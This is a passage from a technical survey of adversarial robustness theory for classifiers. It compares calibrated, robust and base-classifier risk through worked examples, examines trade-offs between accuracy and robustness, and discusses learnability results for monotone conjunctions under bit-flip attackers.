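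Calibrated risk falls as f improves, but it is discontinuous at t = 0. For any t between 0 and 0.5 it is (1 + t)/10, which approaches 0.10 as t falls to 0, but at t = 0 the risk is 0. Base-classifier risk also jumps there, from 0.05 to 0, so ignoring the perturbations that change the correct label doesn't remove the discontinuity.

### Why almost agreeing is not enough

The jump occurs because calibrated risk measures how many inputs lie within reach of a mistake, which barely depends on how large the region of mistakes is. With t = 0.001, f is wrong only on the numbers from 0 to 0.001, but every input within 0.5 of that interval is vulnerable, and those inputs cover a length of 1.001. That length stays at least 1 however small the interval gets, and falls to 0 only when f makes no mistakes.

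*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) points out that an optimal classifier can have a calibrated risk of 0, while the best classifier under robust risk may have a positive risk. This is true in example B, but no other classifier with a nearby boundary has a calibrated risk anywhere near 0. A learner working from data can usually get extremely close to the reference at best, so it gains almost nothing from the theoretical minimum being 0.

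Whether 0.1001 is a fair score for t = 0.001 depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows f and g can move any input within 0.5 of the sliver into it, so 0.1001 is the correct worst-case figure. An attacker who picks a point in the ball at random would hit the sliver for only 1 input in 10,000 on average, and that figure does fall smoothly to 0 as f approaches g. Calibrated risk would probably be far too pessimistic for a classifier that faces random noise or an attacker who knows little about its mistakes.

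The same thing happens with bit strings. Suppose all 11-bit strings are equally likely, and the reference labels a string 1 if its first ten bits are all 1. The classifier has mistakenly learned to require that the eleventh bit also be 1. It is then wrong on exactly one of the 2,048 strings, ten 1s followed by a 0.

If an attacker may flip up to five bits, half of all strings can be turned into the one string the classifier gets wrong. The calibrated risk is therefore 0.5, although the standard risk is about 0.0005. Diochnos and colleagues give a general lower bound for classifiers of this kind, which is 0.31 here, while counting the strings directly gives the exact value of 0.5. With 11 flips, an attacker can turn any string into the misclassified one, so the calibrated risk is 1. If the classifier ignores the eleventh bit, its calibrated risk is 0 for both numbers of flips.

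Robust risk ranks these two rules in the opposite order. At five flips, the formula derived by Diochnos and colleagues gives 0.5 for the mistaken classifier and 0.62 for the reference. The extra bit makes the classifier output 1 less often and makes a 1 harder to reach from other inputs, so an attacker has more trouble changing its answer.

The mistaken classifier also shows that the two risks can be equal without counting the same inputs. Both are 0.5 when the attacker can flip five bits. But if a string has exactly five 0s among its first ten bits and the eleventh bit is 1, only robust risk counts it. The attacker can turn all five 0s into 1s, which changes both the classifier's output and the reference label to 1, but reaching the one misclassified string would take a sixth flip. If the eleventh bit is 0, only calibrated risk counts the string, because five flips reach the misclassified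 string but can't make the classifier output 1. Each group contains 252 strings, so the totals match even though the two risks disagree on about a quarter of all inputs.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove a general version of the jump for bit strings. If f and g disagree at a string z, every input within the budget of z is vulnerable, so the calibrated risk is at least the probability of this ball around z. If the calibrated risk is below the smallest positive probability of any ball, then f must equal g at every string an attacker can reach from the data. In the 11-bit example with five flips, every ball has probability 0.5, so any classifier with a calibrated risk below 0.5 agrees with the reference on every string.

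Gourdeau and colleagues point out that under the uniform distribution this threshold shrinks faster than any inverse power of the string length. With 100 bits and five flips, the ball around one string has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so a single mistake hardly affects calibrated risk. The same researchers show that a learner can reach a low calibrated risk without finding the exact rule when the conjunction is long and the budget is small.

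Near-perfect classifiers can have very different calibrated risks, depending on where their mistakes lie. If f makes a few isolated mistakes in a large input space, few inputs lie within reach of them, and its calibrated risk can be small. If f's boundary is slightly out of place along its whole length, almost every input within ε of the reference boundary is within reach of a mistake, and the calibrated risk is roughly P(M) or more, however small the displacement. A trained network seems more likely to have the second problem than to match the human boundary exactly along most of its length, though it may well make isolated mistakes too.

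### The claim that robust risk never exceeds calibrated risk

Huang and colleagues state a simpler relation between the two risks. In their Theorem 1, the robust risk of f is at most its calibrated risk, provided that the decision boundaries of f and the oracle are "not overlapped". They explain in a footnote that this means f and the oracle are not exactly the same. They conclude that reducing calibrated risk also reduces robust risk.

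The condition has to exclude a perfect copy of the reference, which has a calibrated risk of 0 but a robust risk of P(M). With t = 0 in example B, for instance, the theorem would give 0.10 ≤ 0. The footnote excludes this case, but not every case in which the theorem fails.

Huang and colleagues try to prove that calibrated risk counts every input that robust risk counts. Suppose there are two labels and robust risk counts an input x.

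1. If f is wrong at x, then f and the oracle disagree at x itself, and calibrated risk counts x.
2. If f is right at x, then f gives some point x′ in the ball the other label. If the oracle keeps the original label at x′, they disagree there, and calibrated risk counts x.
3. If the oracle also changes its label at x′, the two agree at x′, and the proof needs another point in the ball where they disagree. Suppose there were none. Then f and the oracle would agree on the whole ball, and since both change their label within it, their boundaries would coincide there. The proof says that this contradicts the assumption that the boundaries don't overlap.

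The last step works only if the assumption applies inside that particular ball, but the footnote requires only a difference somewhere in the input space. Two functions can agree throughout the ball around x and differ far away from it, without any contradiction. The exceptions are exactly the inputs in M for which f equals g throughout the ball, and only robust risk counts them.

A small change to example B turns this gap into a counterexample. Keep x uniform on [−5, 5] with a budget of 0.5, but let the reference be positive on [0, 10) and negative elsewhere, and let f be positive on [0, 11) and negative elsewhere. The two functions differ only on [10, 11), and no attacker can move an input beyond 5.5, so the calibrated risk is 0. Both functions change their label at 0, so the robust risk is 0.10, and the inequality fails.

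The theorem can fail even for a classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary data, as long as it gets one part of the boundary exactly right. Suppose the reference g is positive on [0, 3) and f is positive on [0.2, 3). Near 0, the robust risk is 0.10 and the calibrated risk is 0.12, as before. Near 3, f and g share a boundary, which adds 0.10 to the robust risk and nothing to the calibrated risk. The total robust risk is therefore 0.20, and the total calibrated risk is 0.12.

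Huang and colleagues illustrate the proof with boundaries that cross, so by "not overlapped" they can't have meant that the two boundaries have no point in common. That reading would ignore the footnote, but it would exclude both counterexamples, whose boundaries share a point, and make step 3 of the proof sound for the usual balls around continuous inputs. The proof needs a condition between that reading and the footnote's: wherever the reference changes its label inside an input's ball, f must disagree with it somewhere in the same ball. Boundaries that merely cross usually satisfy this condition, but boundaries that run together for a stretch may not.

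The theorem also requires noise-free labels. If an annotator in example B mistakenly marks the input −3 as positive, a classifier that agrees with the reference around −3 makes an error under robust risk but not under calibrated risk. Step 1 of the proof then fails because f can differ from the dataset label at x while agreeing with the reference.

With the corrected condition, the inequality is probably true for most trained networks, since a network is unlikely to match human judgement exactly throughout a ball in which that judgement changes. But the condition also means that f makes a mistake within reach of every input in M, so all of M counts towards calibrated risk, which can't be lower than P(M), the reference's own robust risk. A classifier whose calibrated risk is below P(M) therefore breaks the condition, and its calibrated risk isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on its robust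 risk.

Even where the inequality holds, lowering calibrated risk doesn't necessarily lower robust risk, because robust risk can still rise below its upper bound. Moving t from 0.5 to 0.2 in example B lowers calibrated risk from 0.15 to 0.12 and leaves robust risk at 0.10. In example A the two can even move in opposite directions. Shifting f's boundary from −0.4 to the reference boundary at 0 raises its robust risk from 0 to 0.15, while its calibrated risk stays at 0.15 until the boundary reaches 0, then drops to 0.

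### Scores of exactly zero

In the definitions of Huang and colleagues, the classifier outputs a real-valued score whose sign gives the label, and the oracle outputs −1 or 1. They count an error at x′ if the product of these outputs, f(x′)·g(x′), is at most 0, so a score of exactly 0 counts as an error whatever the correct label is.

This convention matters a great deal if the score is continuous, as it is for most neural networks. A continuous score can't go from positive to negative without passing through 0. Suppose robust risk counts an input x that f labels correctly. Then the ball contains a point x′ where the score is 0 or has the wrong sign for x. The straight line from x to x′ stays inside the ball, and the score is 0 somewhere along it. That point counts as a calibrated error, so calibrated risk counts x too. Theorem 1 is therefore true for continuous scores and noise-free labels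 without any condition on the boundaries.

In the first counterexample, if f outputs only −1 and 1, its calibrated risk is 0 and the inequality fails. If f instead outputs the score x(11 − x), which is positive between 0 and 11, the score at 0 is 0. Every input within 0.5 of 0 then has a calibrated error in its ball, so the calibrated and robust risks are both 0.10.

But this convention removes the main attraction of calibrated risk, which is the guarantee that a perfect copy of the reference scores 0. Let f output the score x in example B. Its sign matches the reference at every number except 0, yet its calibrated risk is 0.10. The convention does remove the jump, because the risk tends to 0.10 and stays there. In general, no continuous score can have a calibrated risk below P(M) under this convention.

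Suggala and colleagues instead give a score of 0 the label −1. With the score x in example B, the calibrated risk then depends on how the reference labels the single point 0. It is 0 if that label is −1, because f and g then agree everywhere, and 0.10 if the label is 1, because they then disagree at that point. The standard risk is 0 in both cases. We could avoid this dependence by counting an input only if f and g disagree on a part of its ball with positive length. The calibrated risk would then be 0 in both cases, but the jump would return, since the interval from 0 to t has positive length for every t above 0.

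An attack that moves an input in finite steps will almost never land on a score of exactly 0, and it can easily step over a very thin region of mistakes. The measured calibrated risk of a near-perfect classifier could therefore be well below the value the definition gives.

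## When accuracy and robustness conflict, and when the definition creates the conflict

Training a classifier to resist perturbations usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a network given standard training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 93.8% on ordinary test images and 0% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.5%. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable. Part of the dispute is about networks and data, but part comes from the definition of robust risk. When a perturbation changes the correct label, robust risk penalises a classifier for predicting the new label.

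### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each input has the label −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the label with probability 0.95, say, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

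An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is 1, so that they look exactly like the weak features of an input labelled −1. The first feature stays close to −1 or 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a classifier with standard risk at most δ has robust accuracy (1 minus its robust risk) at most 19δ. So a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. This happens because the first feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of ordinary inputs, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow the first feature in at most about a fifth of those cases. The attack creates the same contradiction in the 95% of inputs whose first feature is right. The classifier again follows the first feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all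 inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong label after the attack.

A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Getting higher ordinary accuracy means accepting far less robustness.

### The correct label after the attack

Suggala and colleagues reply that the definition creates such apparent conflicts. If two inputs with different correct labels lie within ε of each other, any classifier that gets both right must change its answer between them, and under the usual definition that change counts as a lack of robustness. They add that people seem to be both accurate and robust at recognising images. Tsipras and colleagues had already addressed this point, noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

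Whether the reply works for the task above depends on the reference labelling. The Bayes-optimal classifier relies mostly on the weak features, and with the numbers above, the attack changes its label for more than 99% of inputs. If this classifier is the reference, then P(M), the probability that the reference label changes somewhere in the ball, is above 0.99. The accurate classifier should then change its label, because the attacked input is more likely to belong to the other class.

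If the reference is instead a person who sees only the first feature, the attack never changes this person's answer. M is therefore empty, and a classifier that uses only the weak features makes sensitivity errors on nearly 95% of inputs. The conflict between accuracy and robustness is now real, but this person mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs and so is not Bayes-optimal.

Suggala and colleagues briefly discuss such imperfect references. Minimising standard risk pulls the classifier towards the Bayes-optimal rule, while minimising base-classifier risk pulls it towards the reference, and the weight on each term determines how close it ends up to each. Their claim that there is no trade-off therefore holds only if the reference uses the data as well as any classifier could. That is a strong assumption for images if networks exploit patterns that people can't see.

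### Why a Bayes-optimal reference removes the conflict

Suggala and colleagues minimise the standard risk plus λ times the base-classifier risk, where λ ≥ 0. Their Theorem 1 states that if the reference is Bayes-optimal and the learner may choose any function, every classifier that minimises this sum is also Bayes-optimal.

A copy of the reference has the lowest possible standard risk and a base-classifier risk of 0. Any classifier that isn't Bayes-optimal has a higher standard risk, and its base-classifier risk can't be below 0, so its total is higher than the copy's for every λ. The same argument works for calibrated risk, because the copy's calibrated risk is also 0.

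Suggala and colleagues extend the theorem to the logistic loss, a smooth stand-in for the error rate, when the probability of each label stays at least some fixed distance from one half. They prove this by taking any classifier whose score favours the reference label too weakly at some inputs and moving those scores towards that label. This lowers the total loss, so the original classifier wasn't a minimiser.

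Adversarial training can still be useful despite Theorem 1. If there is only one Bayes-optimal rule, ordinary training with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier would find it, but Suggala and colleagues give three reasons why this fails in practice.

A nearly optimal classifier can be extremely fragile. Suppose the reference uses a few informative features, and a linear classifier uses them correctly but also gives tiny weights to many irrelevant ones. With 10,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 1 and a weight of 0.01, the extra noise might raise the standard risk from 0.13% to 0.22%. An attacker who shifts every irrelevant feature by 0.18 changes the classifier's score by 18, enough to reverse a typical score of 9. The reference doesn't use those features, so its label stays the same, and the base-classifier risk is above 99%.

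Another reason is that several Bayes-optimal rules may exist, some as fragile as the tilted classifier in the background section. If some features are always 0 in the data, gradient descent leaves their weights at their random starting values, however many examples it uses. An attacker can then exploit these weights.

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when the learner must choose from a restricted class of classifiers. Suggala and colleagues consider a reference that weighs all features equally and a classifier that may use only half of them. The most accurate classifier in this class has a standard risk within 0.1 of the optimum and a base-classifier risk above 0.95. An attacker can shift the features the classifier uses one way and the rest the other way, which reverses the classifier's label but not the reference's.

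### The margin condition

These results depend on ignoring perturbations that change the reference label. Suggala and colleagues then drop that constraint, so the adversarial term counts every change away from the original label. If the original label is the dataset label y, the term becomes robust risk minus standard risk, and with λ = 1 the whole sum is the robust risk.

Minimising the new sum still gives a Bayes-optimal classifier if some Bayes-optimal rule satisfies the margin condition, P(M) = 0. Theorem 2 shows this when the adversarial term uses the reference label of x, and Theorem 3 when it uses y. Such a rule's prediction almost never changes inside a ball, so an attacker adds nothing to its standard risk, which is already the lowest possible.

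Suggala and colleagues tested this on points drawn uniformly from two squares, one on each side of the vertical axis and each at distance 1 from it. In each square, 70% of the labels match the side, so no classifier can have a standard risk below 0.3. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points. For per-coordinate perturbation budgets up to 1, the standard risk stayed at 0.3. Above 1, it rose when λ was large, but with a small λ the classifier remained Bayes-optimal.

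Theorem 4 covers the case in which no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies the condition. Let m be the smallest P(M) among those rules, and assume it is positive. An attacker can change the answer of any Bayes-optimal classifier on at least a fraction m of inputs, and the original answer is right at least half the time on those inputs, so the adversarial term is at least m/2. A classifier that always answers −1 has an adversarial term of 0 and a standard risk of at most 1. When λ exceeds 2/m, this constant classifier therefore has a lower total risk than every Bayes-optimal one.

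But m is at most 1, so the proof requires a λ above 2, while ordinary robust risk has λ = 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that minimising robust risk itself reduces accuracy, though a small example shows that it can.

### Paying for lower robust risk with disagreement

Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The probability is 0.3 at −2, 0.3 at −0.1, 0.1 at 0.1 and 0.3 at 2. The reference labels an input positive when it is at least 0 and negative otherwise.

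| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk | Calibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from 0 (the reference) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Positive from 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Positive from 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Never positive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The reference has a robust risk of 0.4 because an attacker can push both −0.1 and 0.1 across its boundary. The classifier with its boundary at 0.7 labels every point in the ball around −0.1 negative, so only 0.1, which it mislabels, contributes to its robust risk. No classifier can have a lower robust risk, because −0.1 and 0.1 lie in each other's balls, so at least one of them must contribute, and 0.1 is the less probable.

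The boundary at 0.7 therefore minimises robust risk, but it mislabels a tenth of ordinary inputs, and an attacker can move either middle point to an input where the classifier disagrees with the reference. This disagreement doesn't depend on how the reference labels regions without data, because an attacker can move −0.1 to 0.1, a point that occurs in the data and that the classifier mislabels.

Base-classifier risk is 0 in every row, so under Theorem 1's objective the totals differ only in standard risk, and the reference has the lowest. Without the constraint, the reference has a total of 0.4λ and the classifier with its boundary at 0.7 has a total of 0.1. The less accurate classifier therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.25, well below the value of 5 at which the proof with the constant classifier applies.

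If the received number is a corrupted copy and the user wants the original's label, the boundary at 0.7 is sensible, because a number near 0 is three times as likely to have started at −0.1 as at 0.1. If the user wants the correct label for the number received, the change makes the classifier worse.

### Distances between classes in real data

This conflict disappears if the two middle points are more than twice the budget apart. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the smallest pixel-wise distance between differently labelled images in four standard datasets. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from some classes of the large ImageNet collection.

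| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

After setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes were always more than twice the perturbation budget apart. They prove that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has a robust risk of 0 at budget r. An attacker who moves an image by r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from every other class.

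They conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its classes overlap. The first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the other features follow normal distributions, which extend without limit.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Unseen images of different classes may lie closer together, though the researchers expect such pairs to be too rare to affect test results much.

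Separation is also weaker evidence about calibrated risk than it seems, because it shows only that some classifier can keep the dataset labels throughout the balls. A person's labels may still change there. Example A in the previous section had a gap of 1.2 between its classes and a budget of 0.5, yet P(M) was 0.15 because the reference boundary lay close to one class. Something similar may happen on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. The measured distance of 0.212 is just large enough for a robust risk of 0 on the training images, but Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Sharif and colleagues that suggest CIFAR-10 violates the margin condition at that budget when people are the reference. Suggala and colleagues considered the question open for the smaller budgets in common use.

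### Letting the budget vary between inputs

A single perturbation budget has to suit both the closest and the most distant pairs of classes. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) study what happens when the budget is slightly too large. Their reference is a Bayes-optimal classifier that gives each point outside the data the label of the nearest class. They call P(M), as a function of the budget, the margin rate.

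They prove that if P(M) is at most α, any classifier that minimises robust risk has a standard risk within α of the lowest possible. With noise-free labels, it also disagrees with the reference on at most a share α of inputs. The noise-free result follows because the reference has a robust risk of P(M), the minimiser's robust risk is no higher, and a classifier's standard risk can't exceed its robust risk. A slight violation of the margin condition therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all.

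But P(M) can jump, and Chowdhury and Urner show that a budget just above the safe range can leave the most accurate and the most robust classifier disagreeing on half of all inputs. In a two-point example, 0 has probability 0.51 and is labelled negative, while 1 has probability 0.49 and is labelled positive. At any budget below 0.5, a boundary halfway between them has no risk of either kind. At a budget of 0.51, the balls around the two points overlap, the lowest possible robust risk rises to 0.49, and a classifier that always answers "negative" attains it while mislabelling 49% of inputs. A boundary at 0.52 also attains it and mislabels nothing, so robust risk gives no reason to prefer the accurate classifier. At budgets of 1 or more, every minimiser of robust risk mislabels the positive point.

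A safe budget can still be too small in places. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in the plane. Two points of different classes are 0.2 apart on the left, and two are 1.1 apart on the right. A budget of 0.1 suits the left pair, but it doesn't penalize a classifier whose boundary passes only slightly more than 0.1 from a point on the right.

A proposed alternative is an adaptive robust loss, under which a classifier errs at x if it mislabels x or if its prediction changes closer to x than the reference's does. The reference's adaptive loss then equals its ordinary loss, so the definition creates no conflict. Because the reference is unknown, the distance at which its prediction changes is estimated from data. The estimate is the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label, multiplied by a constant of at most one half so that balls of this radius around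 examples of different classes don't overlap.

Setting the constant to one half gives the middle points in the four-point-mass example a radius of 0.1 and the outer points a radius of 1.05. The reference now has no adaptive error, although the required radius at −2 and 2 is twice what it was before. The classifier with its boundary at 0.7 still misclassifies the point 0.1.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* takes a similar approach. It allows larger robust regions where the surrounding data all belong to one class, and loses no accuracy compared with the Bayes-optimal classifier. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also attributes the conflict to the usual definition and proposes a "self-consistent robust error".

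*Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), the published version of Chowdhury and Urner's paper, supports the conclusion in its title with a guarantee for a simple method. The method adds perturbed copies of the data, then gives each new input the label of its nearest example. In the 2021 version, the number of examples sufficient for the guarantee includes a factor of 3 to the power of the number of features. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this factor is about 10³⁷⁴, so the guarantee is of no practical use for images.

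### Classifiers that minimise robust risk

A minimiser of robust risk, called an adversarial Bayes classifier, can differ from the reference labelling even when the labels are noise-free and the learner knows the whole distribution. In *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial bayes classifier*, Frank (2025) reports that when inputs lie on a line and their distribution has a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent, in a technical sense, to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart.

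Minimizing robust risk can eliminate a narrow class. Let x be uniform on [−5, 5] with a perturbation budget of 0.5, and let the reference be positive only from 0 to 0.8. The reference has a robust risk of 0.18, because an attacker can change its label for every positive input and for the negative inputs within 0.5 of the positive band. A classifier that labels every input negative has a robust risk of 0.08, which is the minimum, but its calibrated risk is 0.18.

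Minimising robust risk may also not determine a unique boundary. In example B of the previous section, where the reference boundary is at 0 and the data are uniform on both sides, every boundary from −0.5 to 0.5 attains the minimum of 0.10. Frank counts two minimisers as equivalent if every classifier whose label at each point matches at least one of theirs is also a minimiser. The boundaries 0 and 0.5 are not equivalent, because a classifier that is positive from 0.5 upwards and also at the single point 0 has a robust risk of 0.15.

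This is the uniqueness condition from the background section. When the data distribution has a density, a convex surrogate loss is consistent only if this condition holds. So in example B, an algorithm can drive a convex loss under attack to its minimum without reducing the robust risk to 0.10. For two normal distributions with equal variances, Frank finds that the minimisers are equivalent only if the budget is less than half the distance between the means. According to Frank's companion paper on surrogate risk bounds, the failure occurs when every optimal attack leaves some inputs equally likely to have come from either class.

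Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate how far such overlap limits real classifiers. They spread each input's probability evenly over its perturbation ball without changing its label, which makes neighbouring classes overlap. From the errors that no classifier can avoid on this blurred data, they derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the original label throughout the ball. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 67.49%, while the best certified training method of 2023 reached 62.84%.

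Some of this unavoidable error can come from the definition. In example B, the reference labels every number correctly, but blurring the data while keeping the original labels raises the lowest possible standard risk from 0 to 0.025. This limit applies to classifiers that must recover the original label, not to those that follow the reference at the perturbed point.

Zhang and Sun's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. If whole classes were more than twice the perturbation budget apart, blurring could not make them overlap. Both results can be right only if unseen images lie in the gaps between classes or some images have uncertain labels, like Zhang and Sun's picture of what looks like a cat but may be the back of a dog. Both papers extrapolate from finite datasets, so neither Yang and colleagues' optimistic conclusion nor Zhang and Sun's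 figure of 67.49% seems secure.

### Conflicts that remain under every definition

The losses in actual training probably have more to do with learning than with the definition. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues was right on 99.8% of its training images, and on about 93.5% of them under attack. On test images these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped some methods. For the most robust method on CIFAR-10, it raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

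Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. If a shortage of data fully explained the loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink with more examples. It may still shrink beyond the sizes they tried, but their result fits the view that ordinary training exploits brittle features that adversarial training rules out.

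A restricted class of classifiers can also force a choice between accuracy and robustness, whichever risk we use. Suppose the learner in example B has only two classifiers to choose from, both of which match the reference boundary at 0 exactly. The first is wrong on one stretch of length 0.3, starting at 2. The second is wrong on three separate stretches of length 0.05, starting at −3, 2 and 4. The second is more accurate, with a standard risk of 0.015 against 0.03. But an attacker can reach one of its mistakes from many more places, so its calibrated risk is 0.315 against 0.13. Robust risk is 0.10 higher than calibrated risk for both classifiers, because of the boundary at 0, and base-classifier and prediction-change risk also favour the first. This conflict doesn't depend on perturbations that change the correct label, so a better definition can't remove it.

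## What the choice of definition does to learning guarantees

So far we have compared fixed classifiers. A learning algorithm has to find its classifier from a finite sample of labelled inputs, and the definition of an error can determine whether this is possible. This is clearest for bit strings, because we can count exactly how many of them an attacker can turn into errors.

### Counting the flips needed for an error

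Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are rules that require certain bits to be 1. They ask how many bits of a uniformly random string an attacker must flip, on average, before an error occurs. A high average means the classifier is robust. Let |f| be the number of bits that the classifier f requires to be 1, and |g| the number that the reference g requires.

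If an error is a change of prediction, the average is exactly

|f|/2 + 2^(−|f|)

In a random string, about half of the bits that f requires to be 1 are 0, and the attacker must turn all of them to 1 to change the output from 0 to 1. The tiny extra term comes from strings that f already labels 1, where one flip changes the output.

If an error is a disagreement with the reference, the average is infinite when f = g, because no number of flips produces a disagreement. Otherwise it lies between min(|f|, |g|)/16 and 1 + min(|f|, |g|). As in the earlier 11-bit example, unnecessary bits make f's prediction harder to change, but flips can still lead to a mistake.

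Suppose g outputs 1 only when 3 particular bits are all 1, and f outputs 1 only when those 3 bits and 17 others are all 1. An attacker needs about 10 flips on average to change f's prediction, but at most 4 to make f disagree with g. The attacker can set the three shared bits to 1 and ensure that at least one of the other 17 is 0, so that g outputs 1 and f outputs 0. At least one of the 17 is almost always 0 already, so this takes about 1.5 flips on average.

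| Classifier, when the reference requires 3 bits | Average flips to change the prediction | Average flips to an error under robust risk | Average flips to a disagreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the same 3 bits | 1.6 | 1.6 | infinite |
| Requires those 3 and 17 others | 10.0 | 8.9 | 1.5 |

The 20-bit rule looks about six times as robust as the correct rule when robustness is measured by changes in prediction, even though it mislabels one string in eight before any attack.

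A sensible learner wouldn't return that rule for a 3-bit reference, but it can make the same kind of mistake when the reference is longer. Diochnos and colleagues tested two algorithms on strings of 100 bits, with 30 reference lengths and 500 runs for each. Find-S starts by requiring all 100 bits and drops a bit whenever it is 0 in an example labelled 1. Given 7,232 examples, it recovered references of 1 to 8 bits exactly, so no attack could produce a disagreement with the reference.

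With references of 20 bits or more, the sample almost never contained an example labelled 1, so Find-S usually still required all 100 bits. Changing its prediction then took about 50 bit flips, but making it disagree with a 20-bit reference took only about 10. Its average standard risk was below 0.0001, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

The Swapping Algorithm adds, removes or exchanges bits one step at a time, and its rules never require more than 8 bits. For references of 20 bits or more, these rules needed about 4 flips under each definition. So for a 20-bit reference, Find-S is more robust under both definitions, by a factor of about 12 if we count prediction changes but only 2.5 if we count disagreements.

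### Two rules that no sample can separate

Learning theorists usually ask for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For every data distribution, the algorithm must with high probability return a classifier with low standard risk, using a number of random examples that grows only polynomially with input length. Gourdeau and colleagues replace standard risk with calibrated risk and find that almost nothing remains learnable, even if an attacker may flip only one bit.

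Their simplest example uses dictators, which are rules that copy a single bit of the string. One possible reference copies bit 1 and another copies bit 2. These two bits are always equal in the data, so the two rules agree on every example, and a learner that picks either one has a standard risk of 0. But an attacker can make the rules disagree on any input by flipping one of the two bits. If the learner picked the wrong rule, its calibrated risk is 1.

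Wherever the two rules disagree, any classifier, even a compromise between them, must disagree with one of them, so its calibrated risks against the two rules add up to at least 1. If a coin toss decides which rule is the reference, every learner has an expected calibrated risk of at least 1/2, however many examples it sees.

Robust risk can't fall below 1/2 here either if strings starting 00 and 11 are equally common, but for a different reason. A string starting 00 and the otherwise identical string starting 11 are both one flip away from the same string starting 01, and no classifier can give that string both original labels. Always answering 0 achieves a robust risk of 1/2, and the learner can work this out from the data. The learner can therefore find the best classifier under robust risk, though it is a poor one, but can't identify the perfect classifier that exists under calibrated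 risk.

Gourdeau and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every non-trivial class of rules. They call a class trivial if it has at most two rules and these differ on every string, so a single example identifies the reference. For any other class, they construct a distribution on which two of its rules will probably agree on every example in a polynomial-size sample, although an attacker who flips one bit can make them disagree on a substantial share of inputs.

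Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, contrast this with work on robust risk by Montasser and colleagues, whose sample bounds hold for any distribution and depend on the VC dimension of a class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class's rules can label in every possible way.

This comparison is partly misleading because it makes robust risk look much easier to learn than it is. In the realizable case, the guarantee assumes that some rule in the class has a robust risk of 0, which rules out the dictator distribution. Without that assumption, the learner only has to come close to the best rule in the class, and even that rule has high robust risk on the dictator distribution.

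Two recent papers also measure errors against the original label. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a learner that labels inputs one at a time. It calls a sequence realizable if some rule in the class keeps the original label under every permitted perturbation, and also defines a version without this condition. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* relaxes the goal by comparing the learner with the best rule in the class when that rule faces a stronger attacker.

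### Why conjunctions have a logarithmic threshold

The dictator distribution is artificial, but calibrated risk also causes difficulties when all strings are equally likely. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions if the attacker's budget is at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the string length. If the budget grows faster than log n, no algorithm can do so with a polynomial number of examples.

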